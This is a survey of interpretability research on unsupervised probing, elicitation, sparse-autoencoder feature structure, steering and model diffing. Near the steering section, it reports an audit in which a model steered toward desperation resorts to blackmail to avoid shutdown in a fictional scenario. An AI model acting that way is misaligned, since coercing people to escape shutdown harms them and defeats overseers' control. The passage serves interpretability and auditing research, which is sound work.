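It is puzzling that a random word could mislead CCS at all, since both texts in a pair end with the same word. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain it by combinations of features. Suppose the network has a direction for whether "positive" goes with "banana" and "negative" with "shed". Its values would be as follows:

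| Label in the text | Random word | Value | After subtracting each label's average | After doing so separately for each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Banana | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Negative | Banana | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Positive | Shed | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Negative | Shed | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The value has opposite signs within each pair, so it obeys both rules. The usual subtraction doesn't remove it, because its average over all the "positive" texts is already zero.

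The last column shows the results of their repair. They average the two activations in each pair, which should cancel the effect of truth, then cluster the averages and normalise each cluster separately. With random words, this raised the accuracy of CCS on Mistral-7B from 0.53 to 0.77, compared with 0.94 for a labelled probe. With Alice's opinions, it raised accuracy from 0.56 to 0.77. The accuracy of principal component analysis rose from 0.51 to 0.81 with random words, but only from 0.68 to 0.69 with Alice's opinions.

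The repair depends on the distraction being unrelated to the answer. If nearly all the banana reviews were positive, normalising them separately would remove most of the difference between right and wrong answers too.

The repair also doesn't help when the wording of the prompt changes how the model treats truth. Laurito and colleagues asked the model to judge claims, many of which involve common misconceptions. CCS scored 0.66 with a plain prompt and 0.76 when the prompt introduced a careful Professor Smith. The repair barely changed either score. A labelled probe scored 0.81 with both prompts. I take this to mean that the information was equally available in both cases but less prominent with the plain prompt. Even at 0.76, CCS may be reading the beliefs of an imagined professor rather than the model's own knowledge.

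### Checking for rival directions

Schouten and Bloem replaced the training with a calculation that gives every candidate direction at once. After the usual subtraction, they score a direction v of length one by adding up

−(v·x⁺)(v·x⁻)

over all pairs, leaving out a constant factor. Projections of 3 and −3 add 9 to the score, 3 and 3 subtract 9, and 0.1 and −0.1 add only 0.01. A high score therefore requires projections that are both opposite and large. Standard linear algebra finds the best directions in order, as in principal component analysis, with no random starting values. Accuracy was about the same as for CCS where CCS was reliable, and otherwise lay between its best and worst runs.

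The scores also help show whether the data isolate a single concept. On Amazon reviews, the first score was much higher than the rest. On COPA, a set of questions about everyday causes and effects, two scores stood out. The accuracy of CCS on COPA had ranged from 51% to 68% depending on its starting values. Schouten and Bloem read the examples at both ends of the first direction and found that it separated pleasant events from unpleasant ones. For instance, a sentence about a host serving dinner was followed by two options, that the guests were gracious or that they went hungry. The second direction predicted the correct option 70% of the time.

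This diagnosis is useful because it shows that the rules have more than one solution. But a person still had to recognise the first direction as sentiment, and researchers needed labels to confirm that the second was closer to truth. A single high score wouldn't prove that the direction was truth either, because the random words in the banana experiment could well produce a high score too.

Truth may involve several directions. "Paris is not in Italy" is true, although the claim it negates is false. Using statements about cities, Schouten and Bloem found one direction for whether a statement is true, another for whether the claim without "not" is true, and a third for the presence of "not". These distinctions may matter less in more capable models, since *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that the truth direction for affirmative statements and the one for statements in general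 become more consistent as capability increases.

### Would more rules help?

Hänni proposed searches for several other concepts, most of which nobody had tried when the proposal appeared. Each rule also has at least one unwanted solution:

| Concept | Rule to search for | What else obeys the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | All the rules of logical inference | Any consistent story |
| Preference | The axioms of expected utility | The expected value of any quantity |
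| Conserved quantity in physics | Stays constant over time but differs between systems | Any combination of conserved quantities |
| Value of a situation to an agent that plans | Equals the value of the best available option | The value for an agent with another goal |

For truth, one could add penalties for breaking further rules of logic. If the model holds that A is true and that A implies B, it should also hold that B is true, so the product

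p(A) × p(A implies B) × (1 − p(B))

should be zero. With probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, it is about 0.65. One could also require probabilities to add up correctly, so that p(A) equals p(A and B) plus p(A and not B). A practical difficulty is that models may not understand "if" and "and" exactly as logicians do. Hänni suggests starting with simple combinations of claims about the heights of famous buildings.

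These additions would settle the sign. Suppose a probe marks A as true, B as false and "A and B" as false. The reversed probe marks A as false, B as true and "A and B" as true, which is a contradiction because A is false. But logic doesn't determine which of several unrelated statements are true. Ten independent statements still have 1,024 consistent combinations of truth values, and a novel or a conspiracy theory may be as consistent as the facts. Farquhar and colleagues expect this problem to last, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet.

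The case of preferences is even clearer, because a ranking can satisfy the usual axioms without reflecting what anyone wants. The axioms require that an agent can compare any two lotteries, that its preferences don't go round in circles, that they don't jump when probabilities change slightly, and that mixing the same third lottery into both options doesn't reverse a preference. Suppose lotteries are ranked by the expected number of bananas. A half chance of ten bananas gives 5, which beats four bananas for certain. Mixing each option half and half with a lottery worth c bananas gives (5 + c)/2 and (4 + c)/2, so the order stays the same whatever c is. The other axioms hold because the ranking uses ordinary numbers. The same argument works for rainfall or the number of letters in a prize's name. Hänni acknowledges that the expectation of any random variable satisfies the axioms, and suggests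 using prompts or fine-tuning to make the model's preferences more prominent.

In physics, the ambiguity may matter less. If energy and momentum are both conserved, so is twice the energy plus three times the momentum. A search might find the plane that contains both quantities without finding either one separately, which would still be informative. For planning, a feature with the same value in every situation would also satisfy the rule, so the search would also have to require that values differ. Even then, if the values were all positive, their squares would satisfy the rule too, because the best option would still be the best.

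### Labels that predict one another

More recent work on eliciting answers uses a different kind of rule, which requires a set of answers to make sense together. In Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, the search is for labels instead of a direction. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), gives a set of labels the score

α × (sum of log P(label | all the other labelled examples)) − (number of contradictions),

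where P comes from a pretrained language model and α sets the balance. The first part is high when the model can predict each label from the others.

An example with four claims shows what this adds:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on software tests.

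Exactly one claim in each pair must be true, which leaves four possible sets of labels. Two of them favour honesty in one pair and cheating in the other, so no single idea of harmlessness fits both labels. The other two are consistent, but the model's training on text leads it to assign a higher probability to the set that labels honesty and correct code as harmless. This prior knowledge determines the sign, which the CCS loss left open.

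ICM starts with about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time, resolving contradictions as it goes. It keeps any change that improves the score, and some that don't, so that it can escape from a poor start. Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned models on the finished labels and compared them with models fine-tuned on labels from other sources:

| Task | Accuracy with ICM labels | Accuracy with comparison labels |
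|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| GSM8K (checking maths solutions) | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Guessing a blogger's gender | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |
| Alpaca (choosing the better reply) | 68.0% | 65.5% (labels from people) |

Human annotators were right only about 60% of the time on the gender task, so the method brought out an ability that most people lack. The team also used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The assistant did about as well overall as a version trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and coding.

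Logical rules mattered less than in the original idea of CCS. Removing them made results only moderately worse on TruthfulQA. On Alpaca, the search then almost always gave every example the same label, so the rules were needed to exclude that trivial solution. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the success to mutual prediction.

ICM did no better than chance on a task designed to make it fail, in which the poem labelled better was always the one that mentioned the sun. Nothing in the model connects the quality of a poem with the sun, and ICM can elicit a concept only if the model already associates it with the task.

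ICM's labels could replace human ones in training an ordinary probe to find features. When Wen and colleagues made label sets with the same number of errors placed at random, models learned less from them than from ICM's labels. This is some evidence that ICM's errors follow the model's own version of a concept, which helps in finding what the model represents but is a drawback for finding out what is true.

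### Where the information comes from

It seems odd that a model could improve by agreeing with itself. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, trace the improvement to what the model learned in pretraining. They define the coherence of a set of answers a₁, …, a_N as

log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + … + log₂ P(a_N | a₁, …, a_N₋₁),

which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole set. ICM differs in predicting each answer from all the others instead of only the earlier ones. Debate between two copies of a model, in which each revises its argument in reply to the other, is an exact case of a search for coherence.

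The most coherent set of answers doesn't have to consist of the most popular ones. In one example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and 17.5% choose each of four other combinations. Mayonnaise is the least popular choice for each food, at 30% compared with 35% for each alternative. But mayonnaise on both is the most probable combination, with a coherence of −1.74 compared with −2.51 for each of the others.

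Qiu and colleagues study methods that favour answers with a short description. They prove that a lower bound on these methods' worst-case accuracy is highest when the prior probabilities are as close as possible to the process that produces the correct answers. A pretrained model is the best practical source of such probabilities. However, the theorem also assumes some labelled examples. For the case with no labels, they conjecture conditions under which the search would give the same result.

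The theory also suggests how the method could fail. If a popular misconception fits together better than the truth in a model's training text, the model may assign the misconception higher coherence, and nothing in the search would reveal this.

### The 2026 stress tests

Wen and colleagues present mutual prediction as an answer to Farquhar's objection that many features obey the rules. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of methods on harder data, with discouraging results. Instead of ICM, they used bootstrapping, a related method that needs less compute, in which a model labels examples repeatedly, each time with its previous labels in the prompt.

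They first added distractions to pairs of maths solutions. When a character in the prompt agreed with one of the two, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. On political statements, nearly all methods predicted the speaker's leaning better than they predicted factual correctness, even when the prompt asked about correctness. Bootstrapping did better than the others in one test, on comments from news sites, where it was the only method that did not tend to detect toxicity when the prompt asked about sexual content.

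The next tests used unbalanced data. CCS did much worse when the training set contained only correct maths solutions than when it was balanced, as expected from the arithmetic of normalisation. That arithmetic can't explain why CCS did at least as well as with the balanced set when all the solutions were incorrect. In another task, the methods had to rank safe computer commands above malicious ones after training on sets in which at least 99% were safe. No method without labels scored above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe trained on labelled comparisons of numbers, a much easier task, scored 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 with the 8B version.

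The last test mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method should give confident scores to the maths and uncertain scores to the opinions. The test measured how much of the variation in scores came from the maths, where 50% would mean equal confidence about both. Without labels for the task itself, no method reached 60%, although some classified the maths solutions accurately.

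Combining many probes, or adding labels from an easy task, helped only in some cases. Canavan and colleagues didn't test methods that fine-tune the model, so their results don't refute Wen and colleagues' figures. But their results do show that good performance on standard benchmarks is weak evidence that a method will work on questions nobody can check.

### When rules can single out a concept

Rules determine a concept only if nothing else in the network obeys them. Researchers can often check this without running an experiment, by looking for a swap that breaks none of the rules, such as true for false, Alice's beliefs for the model's, or bananas for utility. If such a swap exists and the network represents both versions, more examples of the same kind won't distinguish them. The search will return whichever version is more prominent. That may well be the right one, as it was for most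 of the datasets on which CCS did well, but the search's success depends on the model and the data rather than on the rules.

When several candidates obey the rules equally well, choosing between them requires information from outside the rules. A larger system of concepts may leave fewer ways to exchange concepts without breaking the rules, for instance if the distances between them must also match. A few labels can also help. If a network represents 50 consistent points of view, six labelled questions could be enough to identify one, provided each question splits the remaining candidates about evenly, since 2⁶ = 64.

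Labels work less well for the most important comparison, between what a model represents as true and what it predicts informed people believe. These two agree on almost every question that people can label confidently. Common misconceptions help separate truth from popular opinion, because experts know the answers. But when a model has information that experts lack, nobody has labels for the questions that would distinguish what it represents as true from what experts believe.

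## What can be learned from how discovered features relate to one another?

Researchers can measure some relations between discovered features before they know what any of the features mean, whereas logical rules connect concepts that somebody can already name. Two latents of a sparse autoencoder can point in similar directions, they can be active on the same inputs, or one can affect the other through the network's weights, and any of these relations can hold without the others.

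### Direction, co-activation and connection

Researchers usually compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which for vectors of length one is the dot product. It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, argue that this number is incomplete without information about when the latents are active. They measure how much two latents' contributions reinforce or cancel each other in the autoencoder's copy by

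I = ρ × π × M,

where ρ is the cosine similarity, π is the share of inputs on which both latents are active, and M is the average product of their values on those inputs. Here are three invented pairs:

| Pair of latents | ρ | π | M | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never active together | 0.8 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Often active together, but weakly | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Rarely active together, but strongly | 0.1 | 0.002 | 100 | 0.02 |

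The pair with the most similar directions has no interaction. The other two pairs have the same average interaction, although one interacts on one input in five and the other on one in 500.

Co-activation shows that two latents respond to overlapping contexts, but not that they are parts of one concept. Latents for Paris and for the Eiffel Tower would often be active in the same documents because writers mention the two together. Whether two latents co-activate also depends on how long a stretch of text is examined. Latents for Monday and Tuesday may never be active on the same token, yet both will be active somewhere in most timetables.

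Suppose a latent writes to the residual stream along a direction d, and a unit in a later layer reads the stream with weights e. If nothing in between alters the signal, increasing the latent's activity by 1 changes the later unit's input by d·e, which measures the strength of their connection. Connections can distinguish latents that have nearly the same direction. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0.96, 0.28) have a cosine similarity of 0.96, but a later unit with weights (0, 1) has a connection strength of 0 with the first and 0.28 with the second. A strong connection shows only that the latent may influence the later unit, and it has no effect on inputs where the latent is inactive.

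### What a map of latents contains

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, tested whether latents that are active together also lie close together. They ran 50,000 documents through Gemma 2 2B and recorded which of about 16,000 latents at layer 12 were active in each block of 256 tokens. For each pair of latents they then computed measures of co-occurrence, of which the phi coefficient worked best:

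φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √(n₁n₀m₁m₀).

Here n₁₁ is the number of blocks where both latents are active, n₀₀ is the number where neither is active, and n₁₀ and n₀₁ are the numbers where only one is active. The terms under the square root are the numbers of blocks with and without each latent active. If two latents are each active in 100 of 1,000 blocks and share 50 of them, φ is 0.44. If they were active independently, they would share about 10 blocks and φ would be about 0.

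The researchers grouped the latents by which ones tended to be active together, without using their directions. With three groups, one was most active on code and mathematics, another on chat and other dialogue, and the third on scientific papers. On a two-dimensional plot of the latents' directions, each group occupied its own region.

Such maps can mislead, so Li and colleagues added two tests. First, they grouped the latents again, by cosine similarity, and measured how well the two groupings agreed. The agreement was 954 standard deviations higher than with shuffled group labels. Second, they trained a classifier to predict a latent's co-occurrence group from its direction. It scored 74 standard deviations higher than with random directions.

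Those figures rule out coincidence, but they don't measure how closely direction follows co-occurrence, because with 16,000 latents even a slight tendency would be many standard deviations from chance. Random directions are also a weak control. The result supports the idea that different kinds of text have their own broad regions, but it gives little evidence about whether two neighbouring latents have related meanings.

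On a smaller scale, Li and colleagues looked for parallelograms, in which the step from "man" to "woman" equals the step from "king" to "queen". Such a step would be a relation that applies to many pairs of words. Their first search among the latents found mostly noise. They then examined the model's activations for word pairs with known relations and found that irrelevant properties were distorting the shapes. Word length had the largest effect, moving "Switzerland" away from "Austria". The parallelograms became much clearer after they removed such properties with linear discriminant analysis, which looks for directions that separate known groups. This method requires knowing which pairs belong together, so the result shows that irrelevant variation can hide a known relation but doesn't provide a way to discover unknown ones.

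### Splitting and absorption

Any map of latents depends on the size of the dictionary, because broad latents often split into narrower ones as the dictionary grows. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a larger dictionary, it split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied splitting with first letters, because the correct answer for every word is known from its spelling. They found, for instance, separate latents for words starting with a capital L and a lowercase l. To detect splits, they trained a probe on the best single latent for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. They counted a split whenever an extra latent raised the probe's F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, by more than 0.03.

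Splitting of this kind does little harm, since both latents are easy to find and name. Absorption, which Chanin and colleagues also discovered, is worse. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for the word "short", both of length one and at right angles. The activation is s for "snake" and s + t for "short". Two dictionaries copy both words perfectly:

| Directions in the dictionary | Latents on "snake" | Latents on "short" | Sum of all values |
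|---|---|---|---|
| s and t | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 3 |
| s and (s + t)/√2 | 1, 0 | 0, 1.41 | 2.41 |

Training favours the second dictionary because it has a lower L1 penalty and uses one latent on "short" instead of two. The encoder can produce these values by reading with the weights s − t, which gives 1 for "snake" and 0 for "short". The resulting latent looks like a detector of words starting with S, but it is inactive on "short" because the latent for that word has absorbed the general direction.

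Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the latent for the more general feature stopped responding when the specific feature was present.

The researchers found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B, where a latent that recognised initial S with an F1 of 0.81 was inactive on "short", and the latent for "short" was active instead. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with a labelled probe for initial S, about a fifth of the general latent's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount in the probe's direction. Switching it off had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. That effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the probe's direction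 from the latent, so the model was using the absorbed part. Absorption occurred in all the dictionaries they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and was more common in wider and sparser ones.

The strongest examples for the "starts with S" latent wouldn't reveal absorption, since they all start with S. Someone who uses a general deception latent to detect deception could miss the kinds that have their own latents. Absorption also distorts maps of how features relate. The word "short" always starts with S, but the latents for "short" and "starts with S" are never active together, which suggests that the concepts exclude each other even though one implies the other. If many specific latents absorb the same general direction, they will point in similar directions, which might partly explain the regions that Li and colleagues found.

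Chanin and colleagues suggest that absorption might be useful for finding hierarchies, because it leaves a mismatch between what a latent reads and what it writes. In the example, the general latent reads s − t but writes s. However, their measure of absorption requires a labelled probe, probably misses many cases, and doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, by which point attention has moved the information about the letter to another token. *Tree SAE* (2026) still measures splitting and absorption with first letters, so it is largely unknown how often absorption affects concepts that are less clearly defined than spelling.

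### No final dictionary size

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) examined whether a large enough dictionary would contain the network's true features. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit is a combination of others). They tested completeness and atomicity, mainly with eight dictionaries for GPT-2 Small that ranged from 768 to 98,304 latents.

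To test whether a smaller dictionary was complete, the researchers inserted latents from a larger one into it and measured the copying error. If the error falls, the latent adds information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it rises, the smaller dictionary already represented that information, and the copy now contains it twice. Larger dictionaries had latents of both kinds, so the smaller ones were incomplete. For example, a dictionary with 1,536 latents had one for "make sure", while the closest directions in a dictionary with 768 latents had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it.

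Larger dictionaries are more complete, but their latents are often less atomic. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six latents can describe a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine can have a latent for every combination and describe the same square with one, so the sparsity penalty favours the combinations even though they add no information.

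To look for directions that combine simpler features, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a dictionary. It described each direction as a combination of about four of its 2,304 latents. The direction for Albert Einstein, for instance, was split into latents for science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. Given descriptions of a direction's parts, a language model picked the matching direction out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

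This is good evidence that many latents share parts, but the decomposition explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The remaining variance could include something specific to Einstein that no combination of the parts captures. The second autoencoder also has a sparsity rule, so its latents may themselves be combinations. Leask and colleagues don't claim to have found the atomic units, and they are unsure whether such units exist. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

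Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, propose a way to compare such choices for image models. They take directions learned from human labels and check whether each is a weighted sum of a few latents' directions, with no negative weights. A good dictionary should be able to express the labelled concepts this way, even if its latents don't match them one to one. The test can expose a poor dictionary, but it does not check latents that match nothing people have labelled, which matter most in a search for unknown features.

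### Circles, curves and subspaces

Splitting can also happen because a feature isn't a single direction. Engels and colleagues found in 2024 that language models represent the days of the week roughly as a circle. In an idealised version, the days are seven points 51.4° apart on a circle of radius 1. The projection on Monday's direction is 1 for Monday and 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, so no single projection captures the order of the days. We need both dimensions of the plane to say which day it is.

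The shape matters for steering too. In *Thinking in Silico*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Goodfire's chief technology officer Dan Balsam points out that a straight line from Monday to Friday passes through the middle of the circle, where there is no day. In the idealised circle, the midpoint of that line is 0.22 of the radius from the centre. Balsam thinks this explains why weak steering often does nothing and strong steering produces gibberish. It may be part of the explanation, but a strong enough push along any line produces activations that the model never normally has, even if the feature isn't curved.

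Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found similar curved shapes, or manifolds, for years, temperatures, colours and other concepts in Llama 3.1 8B. Moving activations step by step between the average positions for different values changed the model's answers smoothly, which suggests that the model uses these shapes. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an autoencoder might represent one:

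- *Capture*: a small, fixed group of latents spans the space containing the curve, and their values give the position on it.
- *Shattering*: each latent covers its own stretch of the curve, and latents for different stretches are almost never active together.
- *Dilution*: many latents cover overlapping stretches, and no small group accounts for the whole.

On artificial data with known shapes, autoencoders captured the curves best when about four latents were active at a time. On Llama, all five types of autoencoder tested spread the curves across multiple latents. For calendar years, some latents were active on years ending in the same digit, while others followed the decade. Someone who examined one of these latents alone could give it a sensible label without noticing the curve.

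To find the latents that belong together, Bhalla and colleagues borrowed the Ising model from physics. They set sᵢ to 1 if latent i is active and to −1 if it isn't, and fitted

P(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ).

The numbers hᵢ account for how often each latent is active. Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between two latents after allowing for all the others. It is positive if they tend to be active together and negative if one tends to be inactive when the other is active. Negative values are informative too, because latents that cover different parts of one curve should tend not to be active together.

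In a test with three latents each for colours, days and temperatures, these links and a simpler measure of co-activation both separated the three concepts clearly. Cosine similarity did not, because latents for the same concept can point in very different directions. On the idealised circle, Monday and Tuesday have a cosine similarity of 0.62, but Monday and Friday have −0.90. This is compatible with the results of Li and colleagues, because direction may reflect the broad kind of text without showing which latents make up one concept.

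When applied to a whole dictionary, the method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a group that nobody had specified, for degrees of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still call such grouping a workaround, because many latents respond to several things, which makes the links between them less clear. It also takes a lot of data to show that two latents exclude each other. If two unrelated latents are each active on one token in 1,000, only one joint activation would be expected by chance in a million tokens, so seeing none is weak evidence of exclusion.

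### Giving each feature several dimensions

A more direct solution is to change the autoencoder. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, replace individual latents with blocks of b latents that are active or inactive together. If z_g is the list of b values in block g and D_g holds its directions, the copy is

x̂ = z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + … + z_G D_G,

and in two of their three versions only the k blocks with the longest z_g remain active. The length of z_g measures how strongly the feature is present, and its direction gives the position within the feature. A block for weekdays could indicate by its length that the text concerns a day, and by its angle which one.

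On artificial data made by summing known shapes, the blocks explained 93–97% of the variance of each shape, compared with 53% for the latents of a TopK autoencoder. The data had exactly the structure that the blocks assume, so this result shows that the method works when its assumption is true, but not whether real networks satisfy that assumption.

Fel and colleagues compared how many bits each method needs to describe the activations of DINOv3, an image model, to a given accuracy. Blocks reduce the number of bits needed to specify what is active. Choosing 10 of 1,000 blocks takes log₂ C(1000, 10), or about 78 bits, while choosing 30 of 3,000 separate latents takes about 239. But larger blocks need more numbers to describe positions within them, so they don't always give shorter descriptions. The shortest descriptions used blocks of two to four dimensions. Blocks that were allowed 16 dimensions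 used about three on average.

The clearest example is the curve detectors of InceptionV1, the image classifier whose neurons Cammarata re-examined. Individual neurons and the latents of an ordinary autoencoder each respond to curves at particular angles, while a single block covered every angle. As a curve turned through a full circle, 59% of the block's variance followed a wave that repeats once, 18% one that repeats twice and 12% one that repeats three times. The wave that repeats twice has the same value for a curve and for that curve turned by 180°, which would explain why some of the neurons respond similarly to both.

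Fel and colleagues attribute the many separate latents to the autoencoder rather than to the network. But InceptionV1's neurons each cover a different range of angles too, and later layers take their outputs as input. The curve may be one feature geometrically while the network processes it in pieces. So far, all the evidence for blocks comes from image models, and researchers have to choose the block size in advance. The axes within a block are arbitrary, because rotating them leaves the copy unchanged.

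### Which features will steer the model?

Two latents can have similar directions and strongest examples but very different effects. In May 2026, Goel, Kauvar and Turner described an example in *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic's series of preliminary research notes. A model answered "Green" when asked for the colour of grass. Two transcoder latents were active on the prompt. Both had strongest examples about green and raised the scores of words for green. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect.

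Their connections explained the difference. The feature with no effect led mainly to later features for hex codes, the six-character codes that specify colours on web pages. The feature that had an effect led to features for naming colours, including one for the word "green". This suggested a further test, in which the question asked for the hex code of green. Suppressing the feature that previously had no effect now changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue.

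To see whether connections help more generally, Goel and colleagues assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, each with only one that steered the model on a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to steer. The researchers ranked connections by the weights between features, adjusted for how often the features were active together. A score of 0 means that the right feature always came first, and guessing gives 0.5:

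| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Strongest examples | 0.457 |
| Strongest examples and promoted words | 0.446 |
| Strongest examples and connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of four, 0.457 corresponds to an average rank of about 2.4 and 0.355 to about 2.1, so connections improve the predictions only modestly. There were also only ten groups, which Goel and colleagues chose to be hard to distinguish by the usual descriptions.

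They also tried the method on candidate features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, using a fictional scenario in which the model could avoid a shutdown by blackmail. Only one candidate had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it. Strengthening that feature made the model resort to blackmail, while strengthening the other candidates did not. An auditor could use connections to decide which of many similar features to test first, but would still need to confirm the choice by steering.

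### Identifying an item by its distances

Relations can also supply a meaning when nothing is known about the items individually. Suppose we know how far apart three colours are in one network, and have measured the distances between three unnamed features, A, B and C, in another:

| Known distances | Distances between unnamed features |
|---|---|
| Red–orange 1 | A–C 0.9 |
| Orange–blue 4 | B–C 4.2 |
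| Red–blue 5 | A–B 5.1 |

There are six ways to assign the colours. If A is red, B is blue and C is orange, the distances differ from the known ones by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, and the squared differences add up to 0.06. The next best assignment swaps red and orange and has a total of 1.86, so the distances identify all three colours without any labels. With noisier measurements, swapping red and orange would be the most likely mistake.

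If all the distances were equal, all six assignments would fit equally well. Similarly, 14 assignments fit the idealised weekday circle perfectly, because moving every day one place round the circle changes none of the distances, and neither does reversing the order. Logical rules have the same difficulty, since any swap that preserves the rules leaves the answer open. To tell Monday from Tuesday, we would need a relation to something outside the circle, such as the closeness of Saturday and Sunday to words about leisure.

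Adding items provides more distances, but the number of possible assignments grows even faster. Ten items can be assigned in 3,628,800 ways, so larger searches have to rely on training or approximation instead of checking every assignment.

### Matching separately trained networks

Finding such an assignment between real networks is possible only if they arrange the same content in similar ways. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on text-embedding models, which turn each passage into one vector so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. Its method, vec2vec, learns to translate vectors from one model's space into another's without any examples of the same passage embedded by both.

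An adapter converts a vector from either model into a shared space, and another converts it into the target model's space. During training, a separate network learns to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, while the translator learns to make them indistinguishable. Translating a vector to the other space and back should also return the original. But a translator that matched every passage with a wrong partner could still meet this condition by undoing the mistake on the way back. A further penalty therefore pushes the translator to preserve the similarities between vectors, much as the correct assignment of colours preserved the distances. In a test on one pair of models, removing either the round-trip condition or the similarity penalty reduced the method's accuracy to zero.

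Jha and colleagues trained most translators on a million short passages for each model, with no overlap between the two sets. They then translated new vectors and checked whether the closest of 8,192 real vectors in the target space belonged to the same passage:

| Translation | Untranslated vectors | Translated, text like the training data | Translated, medical records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 0% | 99% | 60% |
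| GTE to GTR | 0% | 91% | 12% |
| GTR to E5 | 0% | 84% | 1% |
| GTE to Stella | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The results for the first three translations on familiar text are remarkable because the original vectors gave no useful matches. GTE and Stella are both based on an earlier model, BERT, and were already compatible, so their perfect score is weak evidence for the method. Accuracy on medical records shows how much a translation can depend on the kind of text it was trained on.

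Matching also became much harder with CLIP, a model trained on images as well as text. Granite vectors translated into CLIP's space matched 35% of the time, and GTE vectors almost never did. Accuracy from GTE to GTR fell from 81% with 50,000 GTE vectors to 1% with 10,000. Training was also unstable, and Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs.

If someone has labelled the features in one network, a translation like this could in principle transfer the labels to another. But vec2vec matches vectors for whole passages, and it can find the right passage without correctly matching every direction within the vector. Embedding models are also trained explicitly to arrange texts by meaning, so their final outputs may be easier to match than the internal layers of a chatbot. Features that only the unlabelled network has learned couldn't be labelled this way.

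## What responds after a new concept has been trained in?

Matching two networks is much easier when one is a later version of the other. Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on new data, usually changes the weights only slightly, so each coordinate of an activation keeps roughly its old meaning. Researchers can therefore run the same text through both versions and subtract one activation from the other. Such comparisons are called model diffing.

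If researchers also choose what the fine-tuning teaches, they can test a search method against a known answer. They call a model with a planted trait a "model organism".

The answer is incomplete, though, because the experimenters don't know which neurons or directions the training changed. Training can also teach the model things nobody intended. If every example of a trait is a recipe in a cheerful tone, the model will probably learn the tone too, and a unit that changed may respond to the trait or the tone.

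### Teaching a model one new word

The least invasive way to train in a new concept leaves the network's existing weights unchanged. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues added an invented word to the vocabulary of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, and trained only its embedding, the vector that represents the word at the network's input. Because nothing else changes, whatever responds to the new word must already have been in the network.

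Each training prompt was a question followed by "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap. The example answers all shared some property, such as being one sentence long. Training adjusted the embedding to make these answers more probable, both in absolute terms and relative to the model's usual answers. For each of seven properties, the researchers used 2,100 examples based on 700 questions, then tested the word on 100 other questions. They measured its effect as

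(score with the new word − usual score) / (score of the training answers − usual score).

For example, the model's answers normally averaged 42.9 sentences, and the one-sentence training answers averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98% of this gap, bringing the average down to about two sentences.

Hewitt and colleagues then asked the model what the word meant. They put twelve questions to it, and a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, turned the replies into an instruction. To test the instruction, they used it in the prompt instead of the new word and measured the effect again. They also asked for synonyms and tested those in the same way:

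| Property of the answers | New word | Model's description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
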